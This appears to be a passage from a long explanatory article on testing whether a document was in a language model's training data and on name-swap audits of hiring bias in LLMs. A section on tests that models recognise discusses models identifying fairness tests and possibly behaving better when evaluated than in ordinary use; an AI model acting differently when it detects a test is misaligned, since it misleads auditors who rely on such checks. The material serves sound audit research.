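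The team trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models for each test. LiRA clearly beat chance, but the crudeness of earlier tests was only part of the problem. When the team trained models in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was only 0.553. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 made almost no difference. Making more passes through the data raised the AUC, which for one model rose from 0.573 to 0.797 with ten passes. For many individual texts, the result was close to random and could change with the order of the training data, which was itself random.

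*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that when few of the tested texts were in the training data and the tester has to set thresholds without knowing which ones were, a positive result from LiRA is much less reliable than earlier work suggested, at least for models that don't overfit. LiRA's scores are still useful for ranking texts by risk.

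The best evidence on single documents comes from an experiment with random assignment. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B. The model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had published the data and its exact order. The researchers prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by type of source, length and how well the model already predicted them. They randomly chose one document from each pair and inserted it into the training data in place of some of the original text. Apart from these replacements, the official model had trained on the same data in the same order, so it served as a nearly ideal reference.

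The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted into the training data once. In 85% of the pairs, the inserted document's predictability rose more than its partner's, which shows that training on a document once has a detectable effect. But the gains varied so much between documents that the test was weak on individual ones. With a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 3.8% of the inserted documents. A refined score raised this to 8.8%. Without a reference model, no test caught more than 1.6%. If half of the candidate documents are in the training data, 79% of those flagged by the test that caught 3.8% will be correct matches. If only 0.2% are, which is close to the share of the training data that the team replaced, 0.8% of the flagged documents will be correct matches.

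When the researchers set a separate threshold for each kind of document, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition made papers easier to detect, and the test caught about 79% of those inserted eight times, although that figure is based on only about 100 pairs. After the full official post-training recipe for turning the model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

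A real tester would not have such a good reference. However, the team also tried an official run that had used the same data in a different random order, and it worked almost as well. This suggests that an outsider's main obstacle is getting the data and paying for the training, since the reference doesn't have to match the model exactly.

### Pooling evidence from many texts

An author usually cares about a whole book or body of work, and a publisher about thousands of articles. Maini and colleagues' method, dataset inference, relies on the fact that weak signals from many passages can add up to a strong one. The owner supplies a set of published texts that the company may have used and a similar set that it can't have had, such as unpublished drafts. The tester splits each set in two, computes many different membership scores on the first halves, and fits a simple formula that gives most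 weight to the scores that best separate the two sets. The tester then applies the formula to the second halves and checks whether the average results for the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

They tried this on Pythia, taking both sets from the Pile's random split. With about 1,000 passages per set, the p-value was below 0.1 for every part of the Pile. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had trained on neither set.) When both sets came from unseen text, the p-value was always above 0.5, so there were no false alarms. A cut-off of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation, because it allows false alarms in up to one in ten tests on unseen text.

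In a real dispute, drafts would have to replace the random split. Zhang and colleagues object that a finished article is more polished than its drafts, and that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, and that the first book could equally have been about Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the books would still predict the "Harry Potter" version better, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter and none about Leo Osborne. The test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the book. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book, which some authors have cited in a lawsuit against OpenAI, is weak evidence that the company trained on the book itself. This objection is strongest for famous works. Few people write about an obscure blog post, so publishing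 it changes little else that a model might train on.

Banaei and colleagues found that pooling can work well when the texts being compared are matched, but can fail badly when they aren't. With their near-ideal reference, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, at a false positive rate of 5%. With an earlier published version of the model as the reference, the test needed 87 pairs. But when they compared 13 scientific papers that the model had never trained on with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Most of the text they had inserted came from other scientific papers, which made the model better at predicting such papers in general. That general improvement was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from training on a particular paper. Adding more papers can't fix a mismatch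 like this, and only strengthens the apparent evidence for the wrong answer.

### Testing chatbots that return only text

All the tests described so far need token probabilities, which commercial chatbots usually hide. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, use only generated text. They give the model the beginning of a document and sample many continuations. For each one, they measure how much of the rest of the real document is made up of word sequences that also appear in the continuation. They combine these scores, for example by taking the highest, and flag the document if the combined score exceeds a threshold. This resembles an extraction test, but scattered partial matches can count.

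On several benchmarks, the method matched or beat tests that use probabilities. For versions of GPT-3.5, its highest AUC on WikiMIA was 0.64, which is not very impressive because counting words gives 0.99 on the same benchmark. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge the problem with dates. They also built a harder benchmark from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles, which keeps the topics alike. Newer models such as GPT-4o were harder to test, which the researchers take as a sign of better privacy protection.

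Tests of whether a text was in the training data might also become less sensitive as models improve. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues found signs of this in *Uncovering the Tells* (November 2026). They look for contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or other test data in a model's training set. At selected points in a document, they ask the model for the next token twice, once with only the preceding text and once with extracts from similar documents in the same dataset added before it. The extracts tend to help the model predict new text. They help less with text from its training data, and often turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Checking 16 points in each of 100 documents takes at most 3,200 requests.

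On 11 open models whose training data is known, this method separated whole datasets used in training from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.95. The unseen datasets were all newer than the models, so the objection about dates applies here too. Lau and colleagues reply that a difference in date would not easily explain why relevant extracts make predictions worse. This is reasonable, but it does not provide a false positive rate.

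The method did not work well on commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant would instead of continuing the document, so their results were unreliable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that had probably been in the training data scored about the same as datasets from 2026. The researchers suspect that strong models already predict familiar kinds of text so well that the extracts change few answers. They agree with Zhang and colleagues that this kind of black-box evidence can't prove that a company trained on particular data.

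### Membership scores and extraction

A membership test can correctly detect that a model was trained on a text even if the model will practically never reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data. Of these, 713 really were, but the team could not extract any of them with a meaningful probability. Even for the easiest one, someone would have needed to prompt the model with the first 50 tokens more than 230,000 times to have a 90% chance of seeing the next 50. The model was small, however, and larger ones memorise more.

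*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, August 2026) proves that the change in a loss-based score when a text is in the training data sets no limit on the chance that someone can recover the text by querying the model, and vice versa. A model can therefore pass a loss-based audit and still leak its training data. The proof covers every score that uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens as it reads through the text itself, including plain loss and perplexity. It shows that such cases are possible but does not establish how often ordinary training leads to them.

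## Measuring bias by changing only a name

Unlike someone testing for membership, an auditor testing for social bias can easily make a closely matched comparison by copying a CV and changing only the name. This paired test compares a model's decisions on two cases that are identical except for a sign of group membership. Social scientists developed the method to study human employers, and audits of hiring models borrow their designs and lists of names.

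### Field experiments on employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Half of the CVs had distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh and Greg Baker, and half had distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones. They chose the first names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each one. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the birth records but which many people don't recognise as such.

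Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a callback gap of 3.2 percentage points. A White name helped an applicant about as much as eight more years of experience. About 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, nearly always because they called nobody back, while 8.4% favoured the White applicants and 3.5% favoured the Black ones.

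An employer might notice two identical CVs, so the researchers usually sent each employer four different CVs and assigned the names at random. Random assignment makes the two groups of CVs alike on average, but measuring a gap of a few percentage points takes thousands of applications.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment with more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. The companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, and a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the gap. Men and women were contacted equally often on average, because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

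### The same test on language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied this method to 14 language models from eight companies, released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each, making 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. Each prompt included only one candidate, so the researchers could use exact copies without the model being able to compare them.

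The callback gap is the percentage of White-named candidates who get a "yes" minus the percentage of Black-named candidates who do. A positive gap favours White names. When both candidates in a pair get the same answer, they add equally to the two groups' totals, so the gap comes only from discordant pairs, in which the candidates get different answers. The gap is (b − c)/N, where b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a "yes", c is the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and N is the total number of pairs.

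For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in the audit, b was 953 and c was 443. The difference, 510, is 2.12% of 24,024, so the gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names.

Chance alone would also produce some difference between b and c. If the names made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either candidate. In 1,396 tosses we would expect about 698 heads, with a standard deviation of about 19. The 953 pairs that favoured White names are 255 above that, or nearly 14 standard deviations. McNemar's test turns this comparison into a single number:

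(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

If only chance were at work, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for 186. The calculation treats the pairs as independent, although every advertisement appears in four of them. To allow for this, the researchers recalculated the gap on 2,000 random resamples of the advertisements, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

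Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the 1.6-point gap among human employers that they cite from Kline and colleagues. But Kline and colleagues' main figure is 2.1 points, almost the same as the model's. The comparison is also loose because GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, while the employers contacted about 24%. The model rejected roughly 10% of Black-named candidates and 8% of White-named ones, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter.

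### The later models

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by between 0.61 and 3.01 points. Two more did so by about 0.4 points, but these results are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. The other four showed no significant gap. The counts for five of the 14 models show how differently a gap can arise:

| Model | Only the White-named candidate got a "yes" | Only the Black-named candidate got a "yes" | Gap in points |
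|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | −0.67 |

A model can have a gap near zero and still give different answers in many pairs. GPT-oss-120b did so in 2,803 pairs, about 12% of the total and twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but these splits favoured each group almost equally often. Gemma 4 split only 547 pairs, yet its small gap is statistically much clearer because most of the splits favoured the same group.

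Some of the splits may have nothing to do with race. The researchers set the models to pick the most probable word each time and treated the answers as fixed. But Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, point out that models can change their answer to an identical prompt even under settings meant to prevent this. An auditor can find out how many splits come from this instability by submitting the same CV twice under the same name.

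Gao and colleagues also compared men's and women's names in 13 of the models, using 48,048 pairs for each model. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, although the smallest of these gaps is not significant after correction for multiple tests. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap: its answers were yes for roughly 28% of the women and 22% of the men.

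### Did the bias reverse?

Gao and colleagues conclude that hiring bias changed direction between generations of models. The evidence about the later models is fairly strong, since it covers 13 models from eight companies. The evidence about the earlier generation comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo, which was unusually lenient. In the race test, no other model answered yes for more than 78% of candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo's bias may have been typical of 2023, but we can't tell from this audit. Gao and colleagues also mention a small 2023 audit that found no detectable racial or gender bias, but they object that its CVs differed in qualifications, which makes the effect of a name harder to isolate.

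The test was also far simpler than a real hiring system. Each model answered with one word, and the researchers switched off the GPT-5 models' ability to reason before answering. Other question formats can give different results. GPT-oss-120b also said yes to 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the gender test, an unexplained difference given that the prompt was the same.

The researchers suggest that post-training caused the reversal, perhaps because developers first overcorrected and then moved closer to neutral. That would fit OpenAI's models, whose gap went from +2.12 points to −0.61 and then to −0.14. However, the models also differ in size and pretraining data, and the researchers did not compare the same model before and after post-training. Elbouanani and colleagues did, for bias towards countries, companies and politicians, and found that post-training slightly weakened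 the bias but did not change its direction. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because developers may have worked specifically on racial bias in hiring.

### Audits that disagree

Several earlier audits found bias against Black applicants. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites studies that found racial disparities in how GPT models ranked CVs, and a large experiment in which several models scored Black men's names lower and women's names higher. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes another study in which people with names associated with Black women got the least favourable advice across 42 kinds of prompt.

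Recent results don't all agree either. Morla and colleagues tested four models on hiring, lending and medical triage. In the few hiring tests where they found a consistent effect, White men's names scored lowest, which fits the reversal. The effect was less than a third of the standard deviation between repeated answers. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite on race. In its deliberately artificial tasks, every model tended to favour stereotypically White names and women's names.

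The results on gender are more consistent, with some exceptions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used a Japanese setting, found that five models all scored women's names higher, although the difference was not significant for one. *FAIRE* (2025) reports that GPT-4o tended to rank women above men, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the reverse. Gao and colleagues did not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their list of later models may have missed an exception.

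Outside hiring, Young and Matthews gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain and varied the patients' race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons across the models showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. This is good evidence that the models rated the patients' pain about equally, because the study could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on treatment is weaker, because the first of the two experiments could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended strong opioids.

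Roy and colleagues also found no significant average difference when they changed Indian surnames associated with protected castes. Scores for some individual pairs still differed widely. After the researchers removed two required qualifications from an IT worker's CV, one model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 points out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. Such cases are weak evidence of caste bias because the researchers picked them out afterwards from many comparisons. But a lower score still affects the applicant who gets it, even if the differences average out.

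### Dialect and other cues

A model may treat people differently when something other than a name, such as dialect, indicates their race. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues adapted an older method from research on attitudes to language, as *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) explains. They gave models pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, and measured the probability of stereotypical adjectives after each. The models gave higher probabilities to negative adjectives after the dialect, although they were comparatively positive about African Americans when the text stated race. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), this contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were newer at the time and trained with human feedback.

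Newer models show a similar contrast. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested the effects of names and dialect on 19 models in early 2026. In the first experiment, he put different names into 211 short biographies and asked yes-or-no questions about the person. All 19 models called people with Black names hireable more often than people with White names, by about 3 percentage points on average. In the second, he used short texts written in both dialects. All 19 called the writers hireable less often when they used African American Vernacular English, by about 30 points on average.

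The models rated people with Black names as more hireable, but 18 of the 19 also rated them as less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors most often look for and left the others largely alone. This explanation fits his results well, but like Gao and colleagues, he infers what happened in training from the finished models' answers.

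The dialect result for hiring comes from only 15 pairs of self-introductions, which Törnberg constructed by adding documented features of the dialect. The largest difference, 77 points, was on whether a text had a professional tone. Some difference is arguably reasonable there, because the question is about the wording itself, although Törnberg replies that nothing in the dialect's grammar makes it less professional. A difference in hireability is harder to defend, because both versions gave the same facts about the person.

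*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four cues to a user's race: names, dialect, earlier conversations with the chatbot, and an explicit statement. It used 14.8 million prompts in which users asked three models for medical, legal or salary advice. Names and earlier conversations produced almost no average difference between Black and White users. Dialect and stated race often did, and for legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the difference depended on the cue. Three lists with few names in common gave nearly identical results, so the choice of names does not explain why names had so little effect.

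The researchers offer two explanations. Some signs indicate a person's race to the model more strongly than others, and each sign comes with different wording, which can itself affect the answer. An auditor who finds no gap when changing only names therefore can't assume that a user who writes in dialect will get the same advice.

### Question benchmarks and a larger audit

Benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions, are another common way to measure bias. BBQ, published by Parrish and colleagues in 2021, has multiple-choice questions about nine characteristics, including race and gender. Some questions describe two people without giving enough information to choose between them. A model shows bias if it picks the person who fits a stereotype instead of answering that it can't tell.

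Such tests are easy to repeat on each new model, but they mostly measure how a model portrays people. Morla and colleagues point out that they can miss unequal decisions. The questions can also be narrow. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) notes criticism that BBQ relies on English-language names.

Elbouanani and colleagues tried to combine the control of a benchmark with more realistic tasks. They swapped names in sentences that already determine the correct answer, using about 1,000 sentences for each task. The audit covered 16 models, three languages and four prompt styles, and produced 1.9 billion data points.

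For each sentence, the researchers calculated an average from the probabilities the model gave to the possible labels, counting favourable labels as positive and unfavourable ones as negative. They then subtracted the mean result for all the names in that sentence and divided by the standard deviation. A name's final score is its average over many sentences. Unlike a count of changed answers, this method can detect a shift in the probabilities too small to change the model's answer.

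Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. The models also tended to favour female politicians over male ones, the left over the right, and Western companies over those from poorer regions. Asking in Russian or Chinese reduced the bias but did not reverse it. To check that the artificial sentences were realistic enough, the researchers compared the scores with results on real news reports, social media posts and fact-checked statements. For two versions of Llama 3 70B, the correlations were between 0.74 and 0.98.

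With this much data, the broad patterns are unlikely to be due to chance, but it is hard to tell from the scores how much harm the bias would do. The scores are relative, so Sweden's +0.62 means that it scored above the average country, but doesn't measure how often a model would mislabel a sentence about it. The audit also left out closed models such as GPT and Gemini, because testing them at this scale would have cost too much.

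### What a name test leaves out

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that names can suggest ancestry and social class as well as race. When Morla and colleagues checked how people perceived the names they used, impressions of social class tracked the intended race. Bertrand and Mullainathan worried that employers might be responding to social class, so they compared each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who chose that name. They found little relationship. That is reassuring about those employers, but a language model may have learned different associations. Bertrand and Mullainathan also acknowledge that their results may not apply to Black applicants whose names are not distinctive.

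An audit of callbacks alone can miss a name's effect on other steps in hiring, such as setting pay and summarising CVs. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV but recommended lower pay for her, in some cases about 89 cents for each dollar they recommended for him. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that changing the name on a CV alters the evaluative language in a model's summary of it, which can make later hiring judgments less stable.

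The size of a gap can depend on the quality of the CVs and the wording of the job advertisement. In the field experiment in Boston and Chicago, a better CV raised callbacks by 27% for White names but only 8% for Black names, so a test that used only weak CVs would have understated the gap. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), women's average score fell from 7.53 to 6.72 out of 10 when the advertisement used "agentic" language (words associated with assertiveness) instead of communal language. Men's scores did not change significantly.

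A test of decisions also misses stereotyping. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) told models only a candidate's sex and that the candidate had already been hired, then asked for a personality assessment. In Korean, Claude Opus 4.5 rated women about two standard deviations more emotional than men, five times the difference between Korean women's and men's descriptions of themselves. The researchers acknowledge that self-descriptions are an imperfect baseline for judgments about a stranger, but the candidate's sex was the only information the model had that could explain the difference.

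Finally, a paired test can't show whether the hiring criteria themselves are fair, because both candidates have the same qualifications. Kline and colleagues mention a trucking company that the US employment regulator sued in 2019, alleging that its physical abilities test put women at a disadvantage. A hiring model could do the same by rejecting everyone with a long career break. It would give Emily and Greg the same answer in a paired test but reject more women in practice, because women take more such breaks to care for children.

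## How the design of a bias audit changes its result

Audits of hiring models often disagree about which group a model favours. The models may differ, but the way the auditor asks the question could also matter. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) examines an example from a benchmark on charitable aid, in which models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some minority applicants when they ranked several requests side by side. If other decisions worked this way, an auditor could get either verdict by choosing the format.

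### Rating, deciding and ranking

Vohra and Ravikiran tested for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. For each field they took 12 applications without names from Morla and colleagues' benchmark, then put 40 names on each to suggest the person's race and gender. They sent 40,726 requests to three closed models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open-weight ones (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3).

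Depending on the test, the models rated one application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on one, or ranked four, with ties allowed. In the main ranking test, the four applications differed in quality, which disguised the test's purpose. The researchers rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and every place in the list. Only the average over many rankings could reveal a racial difference.

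They planned 36 comparisons in advance. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's. None showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher than White names, about half the advantage in the charitable-aid study. The gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points, with 56% of candidates shortlisted. The rankings showed no sign of a penalty.

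A candidate's place in the list affected their rank about as much as any demographic difference did. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, although the data are not sufficient to establish that the effect of list order is larger. An auditor who always listed the White candidate first could easily mistake the effect of list order for racial bias.

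The researchers nearly made a similar mistake. When they reworded the rating instructions, Black names averaged 3.01 and White names 3.43, which looked like clear bias. But their schedule had happened to assign Black names to weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the applications with White names. Once the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the new wording almost disappeared.

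The paper's title overstates its results. In this audit, only the order of the list had a measurable effect on the verdict, and neither the format nor the wording clearly changed it. The reversal may still occur in other settings. Earlier side-by-side audits made models rank candidates without ties, and Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that this may have produced part of the effect. When they reran the original charitable-aid materials on their five models, both published effects were in the same direction as before, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

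### How many pairs an audit needs

An audit may find no significant gap because the model is unbiased or because the audit was too small to detect the bias. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power.

Suppose an auditor runs a paired test of yes-or-no decisions, and 5% of the pairs are discordant (the two candidates get different answers). A one-point gap then means that 3% of all pairs favour one group and 2% favour the other. The number of pairs needed is roughly

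N ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / g²

where D is the share of discordant pairs and g is the gap. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With D = 0.05 and g = 0.01, N is about 3,900.

With 3,900 pairs, about 195 would be discordant, 117 favouring one group and 78 the other, for an expected difference of 39. By chance alone, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 14, so the result is significant if the difference exceeds about 27. The observed difference will vary from one audit to the next, and it will exceed 27 in about four audits out of five.

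An audit with 500 pairs would have only about 25 discordant ones, split 15 to 10 on average, and would detect the same one-point gap only about one time in six. Halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs required, and unstable answers also increase it. If 12% of pairs were discordant, as for GPT-oss-120b in Gao and colleagues' audit, detecting a one-point gap would take about 9,400 pairs.

The formula assumes the pairs are independent, but requests that reuse the same CV are not independent. Vohra and Ravikiran sent each model 480 rating requests per field, all drawn from only 12 applications. Sending more requests about the same applications would give more precise results for those 12 without showing how the models treat other applications.

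The same problem affects tests of a model's internals. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) studied probes, simple classifiers that predict a trait such as gender from a model's activations. They describe an auditor whose probe perfectly separates sentences like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", with an AUC of 1. On realistic text, where about seven in ten sentences mention no demographic trait, the same kind of probe on the same model gets 0.70. On a sample of 100 sentences with even fewer mentions, it gets 0.55, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Hai and Li derive a threshold below which no such audit can separate a real signal from chance, and recommend reporting a null result below it as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

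### Planted disparities and equivalence bounds

Vohra and Ravikiran used two checks to determine what their null results could rule out. In one, they planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see whether the analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were about right on average, but the margins of error included zero. The method therefore works for fairly large disparities, but the check doesn't show that it can detect effects as small as those in dispute.

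The other check, an equivalence test, is more informative. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a gap of zero, while an equivalence test checks whether they rule out a gap at least as large as a margin the researchers chose beforehand. If the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin, the researchers can conclude that any gap is smaller than the margin.

For rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin at 0.067 positions, the largest penalty in the charitable-aid study, which is equivalent to a candidate dropping one place in about one of every 15 rankings. With their original hiring data of 150 sets of four applications, they could only rule out differences above 0.174 positions. Adding 600 sets lowered that bound to 0.052, which is inside the margin, so they could exclude a penalty of the published size. They disclose that they decided to collect the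 extra data after seeing the first estimate.

The researchers did not extend the lending and triage rankings. The smallest differences those tests could detect with 80% power were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, both well above the margin. The audit could have missed a penalty of 0.067 in either field, so the researchers can firmly rule out a ranking penalty only in hiring. Even there, the extra data compare Black names with White names, while the published penalty was for Asian names. The ratings were more precise, and the researchers could rule out an advantage as large as the published one in all three fields.

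### Tests that models recognise

A model that recognises a bias test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. To see how often models recognise such tests, Vohra and Ravikiran left the test undisguised in some rankings. The same application appeared four times, each under a name that suggested a different race. The models ranked all four copies equally every time.

The models also gave equal ranks every time when the four copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so this result may not show fairness. Later the researchers showed each model its earlier request and asked what the request was for. Given a list of possible purposes, the models identified the undisguised rankings as fairness tests every time. When they answered in their own words, they did so 89% of the time, both for these rankings and for those that varied only a hobby or neighbourhood.

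The equal ranks could mean that the models ignored race, recognised the test, or gave identical text the same rank, as the instructions allowed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A null result from such an obvious test is very weak evidence about a real shortlist, where no two CVs are the same.

The disguise seems to have worked, although the evidence depends on how the researchers questioned the models. When choosing from a list of options, the models called 70% of the disguised rankings fairness tests. But they said the same of 74% of placebo rankings, in which every name came from the same group, so the list itself probably suggested the answer. When the models described the requests in their own words, they called only 2% of the disguised rankings fairness tests, and none of the requests that contained a single application. This is somewhat reassuring about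 audits like Gao and colleagues', which put one candidate in each prompt, but it isn't conclusive, because a model's account of a request may leave out something that affected its decision.

### When an average hides differences between jobs

Pooling results from different jobs can hide bias even in a very large audit. In a hypothetical example, 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs. A screening tool recommends 80% of group A and 50% of group B for the first job, and 20% of group A and 50% of group B for the second. Each group gets 100 recommendations from 200 applications, so the groups look equal overall, although the tool favours group A by 30 percentage points for the first job and group B by the same margin for the second.

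US regulators use the four-fifths rule to decide which differences in selection deserve scrutiny. The rule compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. In the example, the ratio is 50/80, or 0.625, for the first job and 20/50, or 0.4, for the second, but it is exactly 1 when the two jobs are pooled.

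*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in real hiring data. The Stanford-led study covers about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all assessed with tools from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a classifier, rather than a language model, compares their play with that of people who already do the job.

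Across all positions, the tools recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The researchers then applied the rule to each position separately, counting only positions with enough applicants who had stated their race. After they corrected for the number of tests, 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.32% against Asian applicants. The affected positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, estimates that about 40,000 more applications would have advanced if the tools had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group.

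Sorting the positions into broad occupations still hid failures. In nearly every group, the combined ratios stayed above 0.8 even though some individual positions failed the rule. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, and note that guidance on New York City's law on hiring algorithms doesn't address the issue.

Unlike a paired test, these figures don't show whether the tools treated equally able people differently, because the games gave the classifier no names and the researchers did not match applicants on ability. But the figures can reveal criteria that put one group at a disadvantage, which a paired test would miss. The summary's claim that hiring tools increase racial bias goes beyond the evidence, because the study did not have human recruiters judge the same applicants.

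Testing each position separately reduces statistical power. Only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants. Most applicants had not stated their race, and the researchers think this made their figures too low.

### Gender gaps in 98 occupations

Language models can show the same pattern for gender. *Automating Inequality?*, a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, had six models write 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned a gender in the prompts, then measured bias in writing the CVs separately from bias in assessing them. The plan they registered in advance, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, has three versions of the prompt, which describe the job seeker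 as a woman, as a man, or without stating a gender.

Even after the researchers removed direct references to gender from the CVs, a classifier could identify the assigned gender 81% of the time. Audits that change only a name on a fixed CV can't detect bias that enters earlier, when an applicant asks a chatbot to write the CV.

When the models scored applicants, the average gap between men and women was close to zero, but there were larger gaps within occupations. In a commentary included in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, explains that the models penalised whichever gender was the minority in an occupation. In the most segregated occupations, the difference in scores was about 2.7%. Where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening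 was 4.8 percentage points lower. The models also recommended about 1.6% less pay for women on average, or $79 a month on a salary of $5,000.

Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller study. They had a language model score more than 14,000 invented CVs based on the Mexican labour market, changing only the candidate's name and stated gender. Female candidates for truck-driving jobs scored higher when presented as men, while male candidates for nursing and primary teaching scored higher when presented as women.

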